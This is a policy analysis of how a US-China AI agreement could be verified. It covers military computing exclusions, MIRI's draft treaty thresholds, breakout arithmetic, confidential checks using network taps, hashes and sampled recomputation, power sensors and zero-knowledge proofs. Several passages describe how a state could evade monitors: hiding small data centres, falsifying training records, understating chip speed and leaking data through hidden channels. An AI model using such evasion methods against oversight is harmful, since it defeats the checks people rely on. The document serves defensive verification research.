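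Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin discussions, according to the IAEA's *Rapport du Directeur général* (2024). The discussions had not finished by May 2026, when the Delegation of Brazil described them in *Statement by the Permanent Representative of Brazil to the Conference on Disarmament*. The aim is to let the IAEA confirm that no material has gone missing while Brazil protects technical and operational secrets. Brazil points out that its submarine will use low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment. But it insists that Additional Protocols are voluntary, and it has not accepted one. Inspectors therefore have fewer ways to look for undeclared work in Brazil than in Australia, so any gap around the submarine is harder to compensate for.

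South Korea has since announced its own plans for nuclear submarines. The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026) reported in November that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had welcomed the country's commitment to its non-proliferation duties. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Programmes*, is much more concerned, and argues that all three states will exploit critical weaknesses in the treaty and its inspections. He puts the quantities involved at several thousand kilograms of uranium, some of it weapons-grade. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form may be enough for a bomb.

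A computing version of paragraph 14 would make a state agree on each exclusion with the inspecting party, give the total number of chips and return them to inspection afterwards. This would improve on an exclusion that the state judges for itself, but it would be weaker than the original. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by comparing what went into a reactor with what came out, allowing for what the reactor consumed. A count of returned chips would be the same whether they had spent the year analysing satellite pictures or training a forbidden model, and by then the state may have copied the model elsewhere. The agreed total therefore has to cover time as well as chips, and it has to be too small for a forbidden training run, because inspectors would have no evidence of what the chips did.

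### Monitoring chips at a secret location

Some armed forces may be willing to declare how many chips they have but not where the chips are, because an enemy could attack those sites. In principle, a monitoring device could measure what the chips do and send the measurements through a relay that removes any sign of where they came from.

However, inspectors would not know what the device was attached to. The state could connect it to one rack doing permitted work and run a hundred others unmonitored. MIRI's researchers conclude that, with current technology, inspectors cannot verify how chips are used without first knowing where they are. They consider remote attestation, in which a chip gives digital proof of the software it is running, to be at an early stage. Even a finished version might fail if the chips' location stayed secret, since an owner could refuse to install the update that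 turned it on.

A more promising approach would keep the addresses secret until inspectors needed one. The state could hand over a numbered list of its excluded sites, with each address encrypted separately and in a way that prevented later changes. Inspectors would choose a number, and the state would take them to that site without telling them the route. There they could check that the device was properly connected and that no other chips were nearby. If satellite images later showed a suspicious building, the state could reveal only that building's entry to prove it had been on the list all along.

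This would still not show that the list was complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for the use of known ones. Secrecy also has little value for large sites. MIRI's researchers think intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be difficult to find. A state could therefore keep a few small sites secret under a low cap, but it should not expect to hide a hall with 100,000 chips for long.

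### What intelligence agencies can check

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually detect cheating largely on its own. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A full exclusion leaves only national intelligence and the occasional whistleblower, because inspectors cannot install or check the technical equipment and a defence ministry is unlikely to let foreigners interview its staff.

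Agencies can learn a fair amount about the size of an excluded data centre from its power supply and waste heat. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts and 500,000 need 350 megawatts, before cooling. Satellites can detect the larger site's substations, transmission lines and large amount of waste heat. A state could bury the power lines, but satellites would probably detect the digging. MIRI's draft suggests also visiting aluminium smelters, which use enough electricity to disguise a large data centre.

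An agency can use a site's power supply to estimate the largest number of chips it could run. The estimate becomes less useful as chips grow more efficient, because the same 7 megawatts can support more computing. It also does not show whether the chips are training a model or running one. Baker and colleagues describe intelligence as a well-tried method that a state may be able to use without the other side's help, but they consider its effectiveness unclear and note that it is harder for third parties to verify. The United States might be quite certain that it had found a forbidden run and still be unable to prove it without exposing a source.

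For the same reason, MIRI's draft would have Washington and Beijing each run their own verification effort rather than depend on a common agency, and each would receive everything the agency collected. States would also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote surveillance, or deliberately hide things from them. The United States and the Soviet Union made similar promises in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Such a promise would matter most at excluded sites, where satellites might be the only independent source of evidence.

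### How MIRI's draft treats military computing

MIRI wrote its draft to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it believes could kill everyone. Its limits are accordingly far stricter than those of the reference agreement. The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve |
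| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The separate limit on further training exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and released the weights of many of them. States cannot recall those models, but they can try to prevent large improvements to them.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

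The draft has no military exclusion. It would require states to declare every sufficiently powerful group of chips in their jurisdiction, whoever owns it, and its examples include "every supercomputer". That would include the machines on which American laboratories simulate nuclear explosions. The technical body could allow special treatment for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director-general judged safe. Defence is not on this list, although the last category could be stretched to include some defence work.

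Military sites would instead come under the draft's arrangement for sensitive facilities, which has less physical access and more technical checks. In their commentary, MIRI's researchers accept that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring, but insist that someone must verify that these organisations' data centres are not doing dangerous AI work. They leave the methods to the technical body and set no minimum. They also admit that different rules for different sites could damage the agreement if states thought the rules unfair.

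The voting rules could bring back much of what the draft leaves out. The Executive Council at first consists only of the United States and China. It has to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so either government could block an inspection of its own military data centre. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions about how to monitor a site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a suspected state needs three quarters of the council on its side to stop an inspection.

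Blocking an inspection would carry some risk, because the draft lets states respond to credible evidence of a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. A government that trusted its armed forces to deter such an attack might accept that risk. If military computing is to stay inside the agreement, the draft should probably deny each state a vote on inspections of its own territory. Neither the United States nor China is likely to welcome that, and MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for the current draft.

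### Better algorithms

All the breakout times above assume that a given number of FLOP produces the same model from one year to the next. MIRI's draft cites a 2024 estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would take 289 days to train on 10,000 excluded chips. If that trend continues, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 96 days next year, 32 days the year after and 11 days the year after that.

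To keep the breakout time at 289 days, negotiators would have to reduce the cap from 10,000 chips to about 3,300 after one year, 1,100 after two and 370 after three. After six years the cap would be 14 chips, slightly fewer than anyone could own without monitoring under MIRI's proposal. A defence ministry that had built its systems around 10,000 chips would be unlikely to agree to this schedule in advance.

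Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a sevenfold saving by itself, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A fixed schedule cannot account for an invention like that in advance. MIRI proposes banning research that would make training much more efficient, including research on training over slow links between distant sites. Such research would stay legal under the reference agreement, so the two sides would need a quick procedure for lowering thresholds and caps together. The state with more excluded chips would have a strong incentive to delay it.

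### Running finished models

A state could train a model openly, declare the run, and then copy the weights to an excluded site, so it may not need a secret training run. Suppose the model uses 100 billion of its weights to produce each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. By a common rule of thumb, each token then takes about 200 billion operations. At a utilisation of 10%, well below the figure for training, 10,000 chips could produce five million tokens a second, enough for 100,000 copies of the model each writing 50 tokens a second.

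Those copies might search for weaknesses in a rival's computer networks, design weapons or do AI research. None of this would break the reference agreement, which covers only training. The state could also improve the model with a little more training. Ten thousand chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP for such work in about seven hours. That amount is far below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

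MIRI's researchers wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. They warned that controls on running models would have to be more intrusive than controls on training, and might become impossible if states waited too long. Models have become considerably more capable since then, so negotiators can no longer leave controls on running models for later.

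The limits do not all fail in the same way:

| Limit | If algorithms improve | If running a finished model is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on excluded chips | Weakens unless negotiators keep lowering it | Still limits the number of copies |
| Declared totals | Give the right maximum in FLOP, but that maximum allows a more capable model | Show how many copies could run, but not whether any do |
| Time limits | Each closure allows more progress | Give little protection, because a copy can start work at once |
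| Slow links | Fail if developers learn to train over them | Fail, because copies can work separately |
| Seals on idle chips | Still work | Still work, but with much less warning after a state breaks them |
| Intelligence checks | Weaken as smaller sites become sufficient | Can find the site but rarely show what it is doing |

Low caps and sealed chips are the most robust measures because they reduce how much computing a state can use in secret for any purpose. The computing that remains could still do harm. Even 790 chips, too few to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a year, could run about 7,900 copies of the model in the example. To find out what those copies were doing, inspectors would need a confidential way to check the work, and the state would have to let them use it at a site it had wanted to exclude.

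## Checking AI models without revealing weights or training methods

Researchers are designing equipment that would let inspectors check a computation without seeing its contents, so they could rely less on chip counts and power meters. The weights, code and data would stay inside the data centre, and the inspecting party would receive only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a training run was as large as its developer declared.

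### What inspectors need to know

A large data centre holds several kinds of secret, but a finding about training compute needs very little from most of them.

| Secret | What a rival could do with it | What the finding needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copy the model and run it | A digital fingerprint showing which weights the run produced |
| Training code and algorithms | Train an equally good model with less computing | Enough to repeat parts of the run |
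| Training data | Improve its own data, or work out what the model is for | The data for the repeated parts |
| Customer information | Identify customers and read their requests | Only that the chips were serving customers |
| Pace of research | Predict when the next model will appear | The date and size of each large run |

A machine has to handle the code, data and weights to repeat part of a training run, but no inspector has to see them. The pace of research is harder to protect because the declarations themselves reveal much of it. A rival that receives notice of every run above 10^25 FLOP will learn roughly how often a laboratory trains a new model. Daley considers this kind of warning the main benefit of the agreement, so there would be no point in hiding it. Equipment could still protect the smaller experiments between large runs.

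Nuclear laboratories have worked on a similar problem for decades. Inspectors can confirm that an object is a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurement may also reveal the warhead's design. To prevent this, American national laboratories developed information barriers, closed instruments that analyse the full measurement and show the inspector only the result. The instrument may compare the object with one known to be genuine, called a template. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) warns that radiation measurements contain so much information that it is difficult to prove they hold nothing sensitive. The records of an AI data centre contain far more information than these measurements.

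### How a confidential check would work

The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. A check would go through these steps:

1. The operator places a group of AI chips inside a perimeter, and every cable that crosses it carries a network tap, a device that copies the passing traffic.
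2. The tap calculates a hash for each block of traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspecting party. The operator keeps the traffic itself, with a log of what the chips were doing.
3. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own copy, to make sure the tap is sending nothing else.
4. Later, the inspecting party picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into a small, isolated cluster of computers in the same building.
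5. The cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the logged work and compares the results.
6. If the results agree, the cluster reports a pass. If they do not, it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data without releasing the data.

The hashes commit the operator to its record, because a record changed later won't match the hashes the other side already holds. An operator that doesn't produce the data also fails the check.

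The isolated cluster is the most sensitive part because it handles the secrets in readable form. Scher and Thiergart doubted that two rivals could build a facility they both trusted, and this design tries to avoid the need for one. The cluster has at least three separate sets of computers, including one that the inspected state trusts, one that the inspecting party trusts and one from a third party. All the sets do the same work, and nothing leaves the cluster unless their results match. Both sides monitor the outgoing cable through a fibre splitter, which is easy to inspect because it is essentially two strands of glass fused together.

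Even this arrangement could leak a little. A rival could rig its computer to give a wrong answer, and the resulting disagreement would convey one bit, the smallest unit of information. The two sides would need to agree on how many such disagreements to tolerate before investigating.

Repeating the work exactly is also difficult because chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. An honest operator might therefore fail the check. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce the rounding if the operator has logged details such as the type of chip, the software versions and how it divided the work. The demonstration used a model with about four billion weights, which is small by current standards, and covered running a model rather than training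 one.

This gap matters because the reference agreement is about training, and most of the data that chips exchange during training never crosses the perimeter around a small group of them. Inspectors would have to draw the perimeter around the whole training cluster or tap the much faster cables inside it.

### How much of a run to repeat

Repeating an entire training run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would check a sample. If a share p of the record is false and they check n pieces at random, their chance of finding at least one false piece is:

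1 − (1 − p)^n

In the three-hall example, the operator of hall B could have hidden a forbidden run by declaring 3 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that used only 2 × 10^25. A third of the record would then be false, and inspectors who checked ten pieces of it would have a 98% chance of catching the false declaration.

If each piece covers an hour of work by hall B's 10,000 chips, ten pieces amount to 100,000 chip-hours. A checking cluster of 1,000 similar chips could repeat them in just over four days, but a single rack of 60 would need more than two months. Ten-minute pieces would cut the rack's time to less than two weeks, but the operator would have to save the half-trained model six times as often to provide a starting point for each piece.

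Catching smaller violations takes more checks. If 1% of the record is false, inspectors would need about 300 checks to be 95% sure of finding a false piece. This number does not depend on the size of the data centre, which makes sampling attractive for the largest sites.

Baker and colleagues list two unsolved problems that could undermine such a check. An operator might design its code and data so that a false record passes when inspectors rerun only parts of the recorded work. It might also keep an accurate record but understate how fast its chips work. The earlier calculation assumed that hall B's chips reached 40% of their top speed. At 50%, they would finish the declared run in about 69 days instead of 87, leaving enough of the 90-day period for another 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just short of a forbidden run. Inspectors therefore need a reliable estimate of the highest speed the chips could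 have reached on that work.

### Security features inside the chips

Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which encrypts data in use and provides signed proof of the running software. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any technical method. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests using them to test models as well. The chips would run only code that both sides had approved, and would confirm that the model under test was the one the developer had trained or deployed. The *Summary* adds that existing AI chips may not be secure enough.

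In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted a workshop where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), confidential computing gives limited protection against skilled physical attacks and is usually unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

The larger problem is that a Chinese official would have to trust the American company that makes the chips to resist its own government. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, recall long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that each bloc could make its own security processor, and that every device could contain both and lock itself if their outputs differed. They roughly estimate that this might raise the cost of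 the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

### Network taps

Taps can go into existing data centres, so states would not have to wait for a new generation of chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway that calculates the hashes and removes hidden signals from the timing and labelling of the traffic. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. For a full system, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* aims for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

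A related proposal, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, focuses on data leaving the perimeter. If the outgoing data can be predicted almost exactly from a permitted computation, it has little room to hide the results of a forbidden one. This could work well against secret training because a finished model is so large. Sending out a model with a trillion eight-bit weights through a hidden channel that carries 1,000 bits a second would take about 250 years. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying out a storage drive.

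In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, with racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team tries to defeat the equipment there, controls the test plan, and publishes the results, including the failures.

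### Power sensors

Sensors measure a chip from outside, so they do not depend on software that the operator controls. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers attached a probe to the power supply of a single AI chip and made 1,610 recordings of the chip's current. The recordings covered 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, and 680 captured attempts to deceive the probe. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes similar measurements on an H200 chip.

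These tests covered single chips, but a data centre has thousands. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computing a given power record allows, but leaves open how tightly analogue sensors can constrain an operator who is trying to cheat.

Sensors give a coarse picture, which *AViD Workshop 2026* counts as an advantage where states are most worried about leaks. But researchers have reconstructed the internal layout of AI models from a chip's magnetic emissions, so an inspected state would have good reason to limit how finely a sensor could measure.

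### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. As *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains, a checker should almost always accept a true claim from an honest party, and a dishonest party should have only a small chance of getting a false claim accepted. An operator could prove that a certain model produced a certain output without showing anyone the weights or putting them on a rival's computer.

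The proofs take far more computing than the processing they verify. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, one system needed 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. The same chip can do the processing, about 5 × 10^13 operations, in less than a second. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, also call the extra work in existing systems prohibitive. The gap has narrowed over the past two years, and *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for the leading models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. Some researchers are trying to extend the method to the amount of computation in a training run.

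Standard versions of these proofs also require the operator to publish the model's architecture, which a laboratory may want to hide. A proof that one computation took place does not rule out another on the chips next to it, so inspectors would still have to account for the rest of the site.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Secrecy | Cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security | Good if both sides trust the chip | Insecure chips may need replacing | Available on some chips, but too weak against a hostile state |
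| Network taps and repeated work | Only hashes and a verdict leave the site | Target of less than 10% of hardware costs | Pilot on one rack |
| Power sensors | Coarse data, though emissions can reveal a model's layout | New sensors, plus a trusted cluster for analysis | Tests on single chips |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Weights stay hidden, but usually not the architecture | Far more computing than the work they prove | Usable only on small samples |

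Network taps combined with repeated work look like the best choice for the next few years. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 specialists at a workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on that combination. But Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around all the technical methods until much more research and testing is done, and the pilots are still far from the scale of a 10,000-chip cluster. Cankaya also found almost no researchers in China working on verification for treaties. It would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept a system that only Western engineers had designed and attacked, however good it was.

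### When harmless records stop being harmless

Daley's warning about harmless-looking reports applies even to very narrow ones. A long series of reports that each show only a total might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of when chips were available might show how reliable a country's computing is. A narrow report could also help a rival estimate when the next model will be ready, if the rival combined it with satellite images, job advertisements, publications and chip shipments.

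Such fears reinforce the cycle in which secrecy creates doubt, which leads to demands for more intrusive monitoring. Better analytical tools can worsen each stage, so improving the monitoring equipment may make an agreement harder to reach.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to explain why the demand for proof can keep rising. In the debate over a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of discovery. An opponent of an AI agreement could cite the possibility of hidden channels or faked training records in the same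 way.

Confidential checking removes part of this problem. If only hashes leave the building, a rival can't store the underlying records and analyse them later with better tools. The rival could still learn something from the number of hashes, since a busy data centre would probably produce more than an idle one.

The design could also frighten an honest state because the operator keeps old records, which inspectors can examine again with newer software. This is useful against a cheat, who would have to guess what future software might find, but a state signing the agreement cannot know what questions it will later have to answer. The state would probably insist on approving each new program before it ran on the isolated cluster.

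Checking old records also takes time. Daley points out that the agreement provides no warning if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the state has finished and copied the model. For the reference agreement, at least some sampling would have to happen during a run.

### Filterability

Daley's proposed remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. Inspectors should not merely promise to ignore unrelated secrets. The equipment and the rules should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspecting party collected, kept and passed on. The technical body would have to:

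- specify what each monitoring method could reveal beyond the compliance finding
- test how much leaks when inspectors ask many questions or combine the answers with other data
- limit how long anyone keeps the information
- give the inspected state records it can audit

The second requirement is the hardest to meet. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a system in which an AI auditor reads private files and answers simple questions about them. It can reply only true, false, unsure or error, so each answer reveals at most two bits. Forty answers would reveal at most 80 bits, a negligible fraction of a model's weights, but if the questions were well chosen, they could establish whether the model was built for targeting, which languages it covered and whether its developer had found a way to train over slow links. Limiting the number of bits therefore protects the weights very well but does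 little to protect strategic secrets. The operator can ask to approve each question in advance, which helps, although refusing one would itself raise suspicion.

Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks and found ways to reduce it. This is encouraging because it lets engineers measure leakage instead of relying on inspectors' promises to avoid it. But Daley cautions that these results do not establish filterability for a whole agreement, under which a hostile state could combine answers from many sites over several years. Equipment also cannot control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources. He expects filterability to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it.

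To limit exaggerated doubts, he would also have testers attack the equipment under assumptions both sides had agreed on beforehand, and have independent teams repeat the tests. A trusted panel could keep the attack methods secret and publish the conclusions with their margins of error. Critics could still object to a weakness, but they would have to show that it was more serious than the tests had found.

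### Confidentiality rules for inspectors

International inspectorates have so far protected confidential information mainly through rules for their staff. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement obliges the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" it learns through its work. It also bars the agency from passing inspection information to other states, apart from limited reporting to its Board of Governors.

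The Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate annex on confidentiality. OPCW staff may see confidential information only if their work requires it, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The director-general must investigate suspected breaches and can waive an employee's immunity from prosecution in serious cases. A special commission considers disputes over breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW, but the OPCW itself is not liable for leaks by its staff.

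Such rules discourage carelessness and petty theft, but they are a weak defence against an inspector who secretly works for a government, since that government would hardly punish its own agent. The harm from stolen weights would also be harder to undo than the harm from theft at most chemical plants, because a stolen chemical process still has to be turned into a working factory, while stolen weights can run on any suitable cluster the same day. AI inspectors should therefore never hold the weights, and staff rules should cover the less damaging things inspectors can't avoid seeing, such as the layout of a hall.

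MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require its technical body to pass everything to the United States and China unfiltered, which is almost the opposite of the IAEA's approach. This would stop that body from hiding evidence of a violation. But anything the equipment let through would go straight to the rival's intelligence services, so the equipment would have to provide all the protection.

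### Confidential checks at military sites

If these tools worked perfectly, they could replace most military exclusions. Inspectors at the classified hall C could learn that its chips had not trained a forbidden model, without learning anything about the defence work the chips had done instead. Help Net Security describes a similar proposal, in which states would agree on what to share about the weights, code, training data and logs of military models, with privacy protections so that nobody had to hand over everything. Aarne and Petrie also say their devices might be used at sensitive facilities.

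For now, a defence ministry would have good reasons to refuse. The network-tap design puts computers that the rival trusts in the same building as the secret work, and those computers process some of that work in readable form. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* acknowledges that even a few bits leaking from that cluster could matter. The design also depends on on-site inspections, so it would not suit a base whose location is secret. Participants at the Berkeley workshop found that taps might conflict with the strictest security standard for AI data centres, which has its own requirements for encrypted traffic.

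The result of a check may also be sensitive. A company loses little when inspectors confirm that it trained one model of a declared size. But an intelligence agency might want to keep secret that it was training a large model at all, and no method of checking can confirm that without revealing it.

Military sites could start with a simpler method, such as the power meter in the hall C example, which doesn't require a rival's computer to handle classified data. The meter's wide margin of error would matter less in a hall with few chips, so it would suit a low cap on excluded computing. Zero-knowledge proofs might later allow more precise checks, also without giving classified data to a rival's computer, if they come to require little enough computation and stop exposing the model's architecture.

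For the next few years, confidential checking will mostly protect company secrets, but it could still reduce how much military computing states exclude. In the earlier example, a defence ministry rented 1,000 of a company's 10,000 chips to study satellite pictures. If inspectors could check the whole data centre without seeing the pictures or the ministry's version of the model, the ministry would have much less reason to ask for an exclusion.

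## What Washington and Beijing would need before consenting

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, warn each other of incidents and keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these agreements involves inspectors, so what each government would demand in return for admitting them must be inferred from its laws, institutions and conduct in earlier negotiations.

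### The agreements of 2026

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the autumn summits of 2026, called this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. The Geneva talks ended when the American administration changed.

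The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CCTV News' *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the delegation leaders. Neither man runs the armed forces or intelligence agencies whose computing an inspection agreement would have to address.

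Xi then visited Washington. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced plans for an AI incident channel, a further dialogue in November and a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House did not specify what would count as an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

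On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue would also cover methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In September, President Donald Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is much narrower, since it would let a machine make many smaller decisions alone. In the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Yang and Wang (2026) report that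 Xi called for guarding against AI safety risks and keeping AI under human control, but do not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted at the end of November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one mentions verification. They also don't describe a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the round due in November took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

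Beijing's other statements concern who should make the rules. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman welcomed further talks with Washington but described the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. When a reporter asked about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, another spokesperson objected to closed and exclusive groups (Yicai, *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子*, 2026). China might therefore want an inspectorate that other countries could join, even if Washington and Beijing first negotiated its rules in private.

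### What scholars have proposed

Researchers outside government have discussed verification openly. On 24 November 2026 twelve Chinese and Western authors published a joint paper, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They start from commitments both countries share and ask how to turn these into checkable claims. They give three approaches to verification. Judging by their names, these are supervision by people and institutions (oversight-based), technical proofs of what a computer did (proof-based), and checks on chips and data centres (infrastructure-based).

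The paper's abstract does not mention military systems or national-security exclusions. It refers to practical arrangements acceptable to both sides and to research on verification that both would trust. It says that finding such arrangements will require further testing and involvement from public authorities and industry. The paper is good evidence that Chinese and American scholars can discuss the subject in some detail, but it does not commit either government.

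Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that it is a mistake to wait for trust before cooperating, because Cold War arms control used verification to make trust less necessary. Dong wants checks that are continuous, independent and jointly designed, and that do not expose model weights or trade secrets. According to Dong, Beijing distrusts existing safety tests because American institutions wrote them for American companies' products. A Chinese pledge that no outsider can check does little to reassure Washington. If Dong's account of Beijing is right, Chinese engineers would have to help build the monitoring equipment before their government would let it into a Chinese data centre.

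MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), goes much further than the joint paper. The necessary tools also have support within the companies. Amodo reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to back work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, though asking for tools is still far from accepting Chinese inspectors.

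### What Washington would need

A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators who vote, so 34 opponents can defeat it. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, and opponents argued, among other things, that a state could hide small tests. A senator could similarly argue that a broad exclusion for Chinese military computing would let China hide violations. But senators would also want to protect American secrets, as they did when they attached conditions to the Additional Protocol. Each clause that protected the Pentagon would make the agreement harder to verify if it also applied to China.

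A president can reach a loose understanding like the one in Shenzhen without the Senate, but inspections would probably require a treaty or legislation. A 1961 law requires one or the other for arms-control obligations that limit American armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. Even if an AI agreement fell outside that law, the government would probably need legislation to make unwilling companies admit foreign inspectors.

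The administration would have to agree on a text before the Senate saw it. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" between the people who know how to test advanced models and the more powerful agencies, which have little experience testing them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, has the most expertise but cannot license models or stop their release. The National Security Agency has far more influence and will insist on a major role. The Energy Department has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024. Treasury leads the talks with China but has only a small staff for AI.

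Several agencies' demands can add up to a large exclusion even if none of them has a formal veto. Suppose the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department each insist on keeping 10,000 chips hidden from inspectors. The White House can satisfy all of them by asking to exclude 30,000. On the figures used earlier, that many chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 96 days, compared with 289 days for 10,000 chips.

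The US government has also started to treat parts of commercial AI as classified. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to give agencies up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The benchmark for deciding which models qualify is secret, because publishing it could reveal what the agencies know about cyberattacks. An inspection that checked a model for dangerous abilities might therefore involve classified information even at a company with no military customers. Inspections of training compute would mostly avoid this problem.

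The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches, creates a further difficulty, more for commercial data centres than for military ones. The government can admit anyone it chooses to its own sites, but officials generally need a warrant to enter a private site if the owner refuses. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that officials can obtain a warrant for a workplace safety inspection without suspecting a violation if they chose the site under a neutral plan. The same principle could probably support a warrant for a random visit to a large data centre.

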